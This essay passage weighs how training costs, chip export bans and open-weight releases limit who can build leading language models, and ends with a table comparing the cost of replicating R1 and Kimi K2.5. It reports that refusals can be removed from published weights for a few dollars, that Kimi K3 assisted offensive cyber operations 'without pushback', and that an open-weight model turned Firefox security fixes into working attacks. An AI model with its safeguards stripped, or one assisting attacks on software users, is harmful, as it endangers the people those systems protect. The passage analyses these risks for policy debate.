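Money may not be the main obstacle for those who have some. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive said money had never been the company's problem, and blamed the American bans on exporting advanced chips. The bans may have slowed DeepSeek and Moonshot down, but both have still come close to the leading models. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of getting restricted chips through Thailand. If that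 is true, at least one company found the ban worth evading, which suggests that the chips are hard to do without.

These barriers, such as high training costs, limit how many organisations can make a leading model, but they would protect the public well only if all of those organisations kept their models private. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon have all given weights away. Once one well-funded company publishes a model, a group with no chip factory, no research staff and very little money can download it and pay a few dollars to remove the refusals.

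The cost of training then matters mainly for how long it delays that release, though a delay of a few months may be valuable. Suppose a new closed model can find security flaws in a web browser, and the browser's maker uses it to repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. After four months, 41% of the flaws would be left for an open-weight model to find, and after seven months, 21%. This is part of the reason for giving defenders early access to models like Mythos.

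Delay helps less when fixes reach users slowly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Some dangers have no fix. Six months' notice of a robot that will kill on command would give a government time to pass a law, but people would be just as vulnerable to the robot.

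| | R1, following o1 | Kimi K2.5, following GPT-5 | Small models distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the original | No reliable figure | About 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, a speculative estimate | About $5.9 million for R1's final training runs |
| Cost of the copy | About $5.9 million for the final training runs | About 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations | About $10,000 for the examples, with no figure for the training |
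| Time | Just over 4 months | Less than 6 months | No reliable figure, but released with R1 |
| People | 18 core contributors and more than 100 others | No reliable figure | Part of the R1 team |
| What they already knew | OpenAI's outline of its method, and how to train large models | How to build Moonshot's earlier models | Everything about R1 |
| Why they did it | To develop reasoning without human examples | To compete with the leading models | To give more people cheap access to a reasoning model |
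| Result and losses | Similar mathematics and coding, but weaker factual knowledge | A slightly lower overall score | Better reasoning than earlier versions of the same small models |
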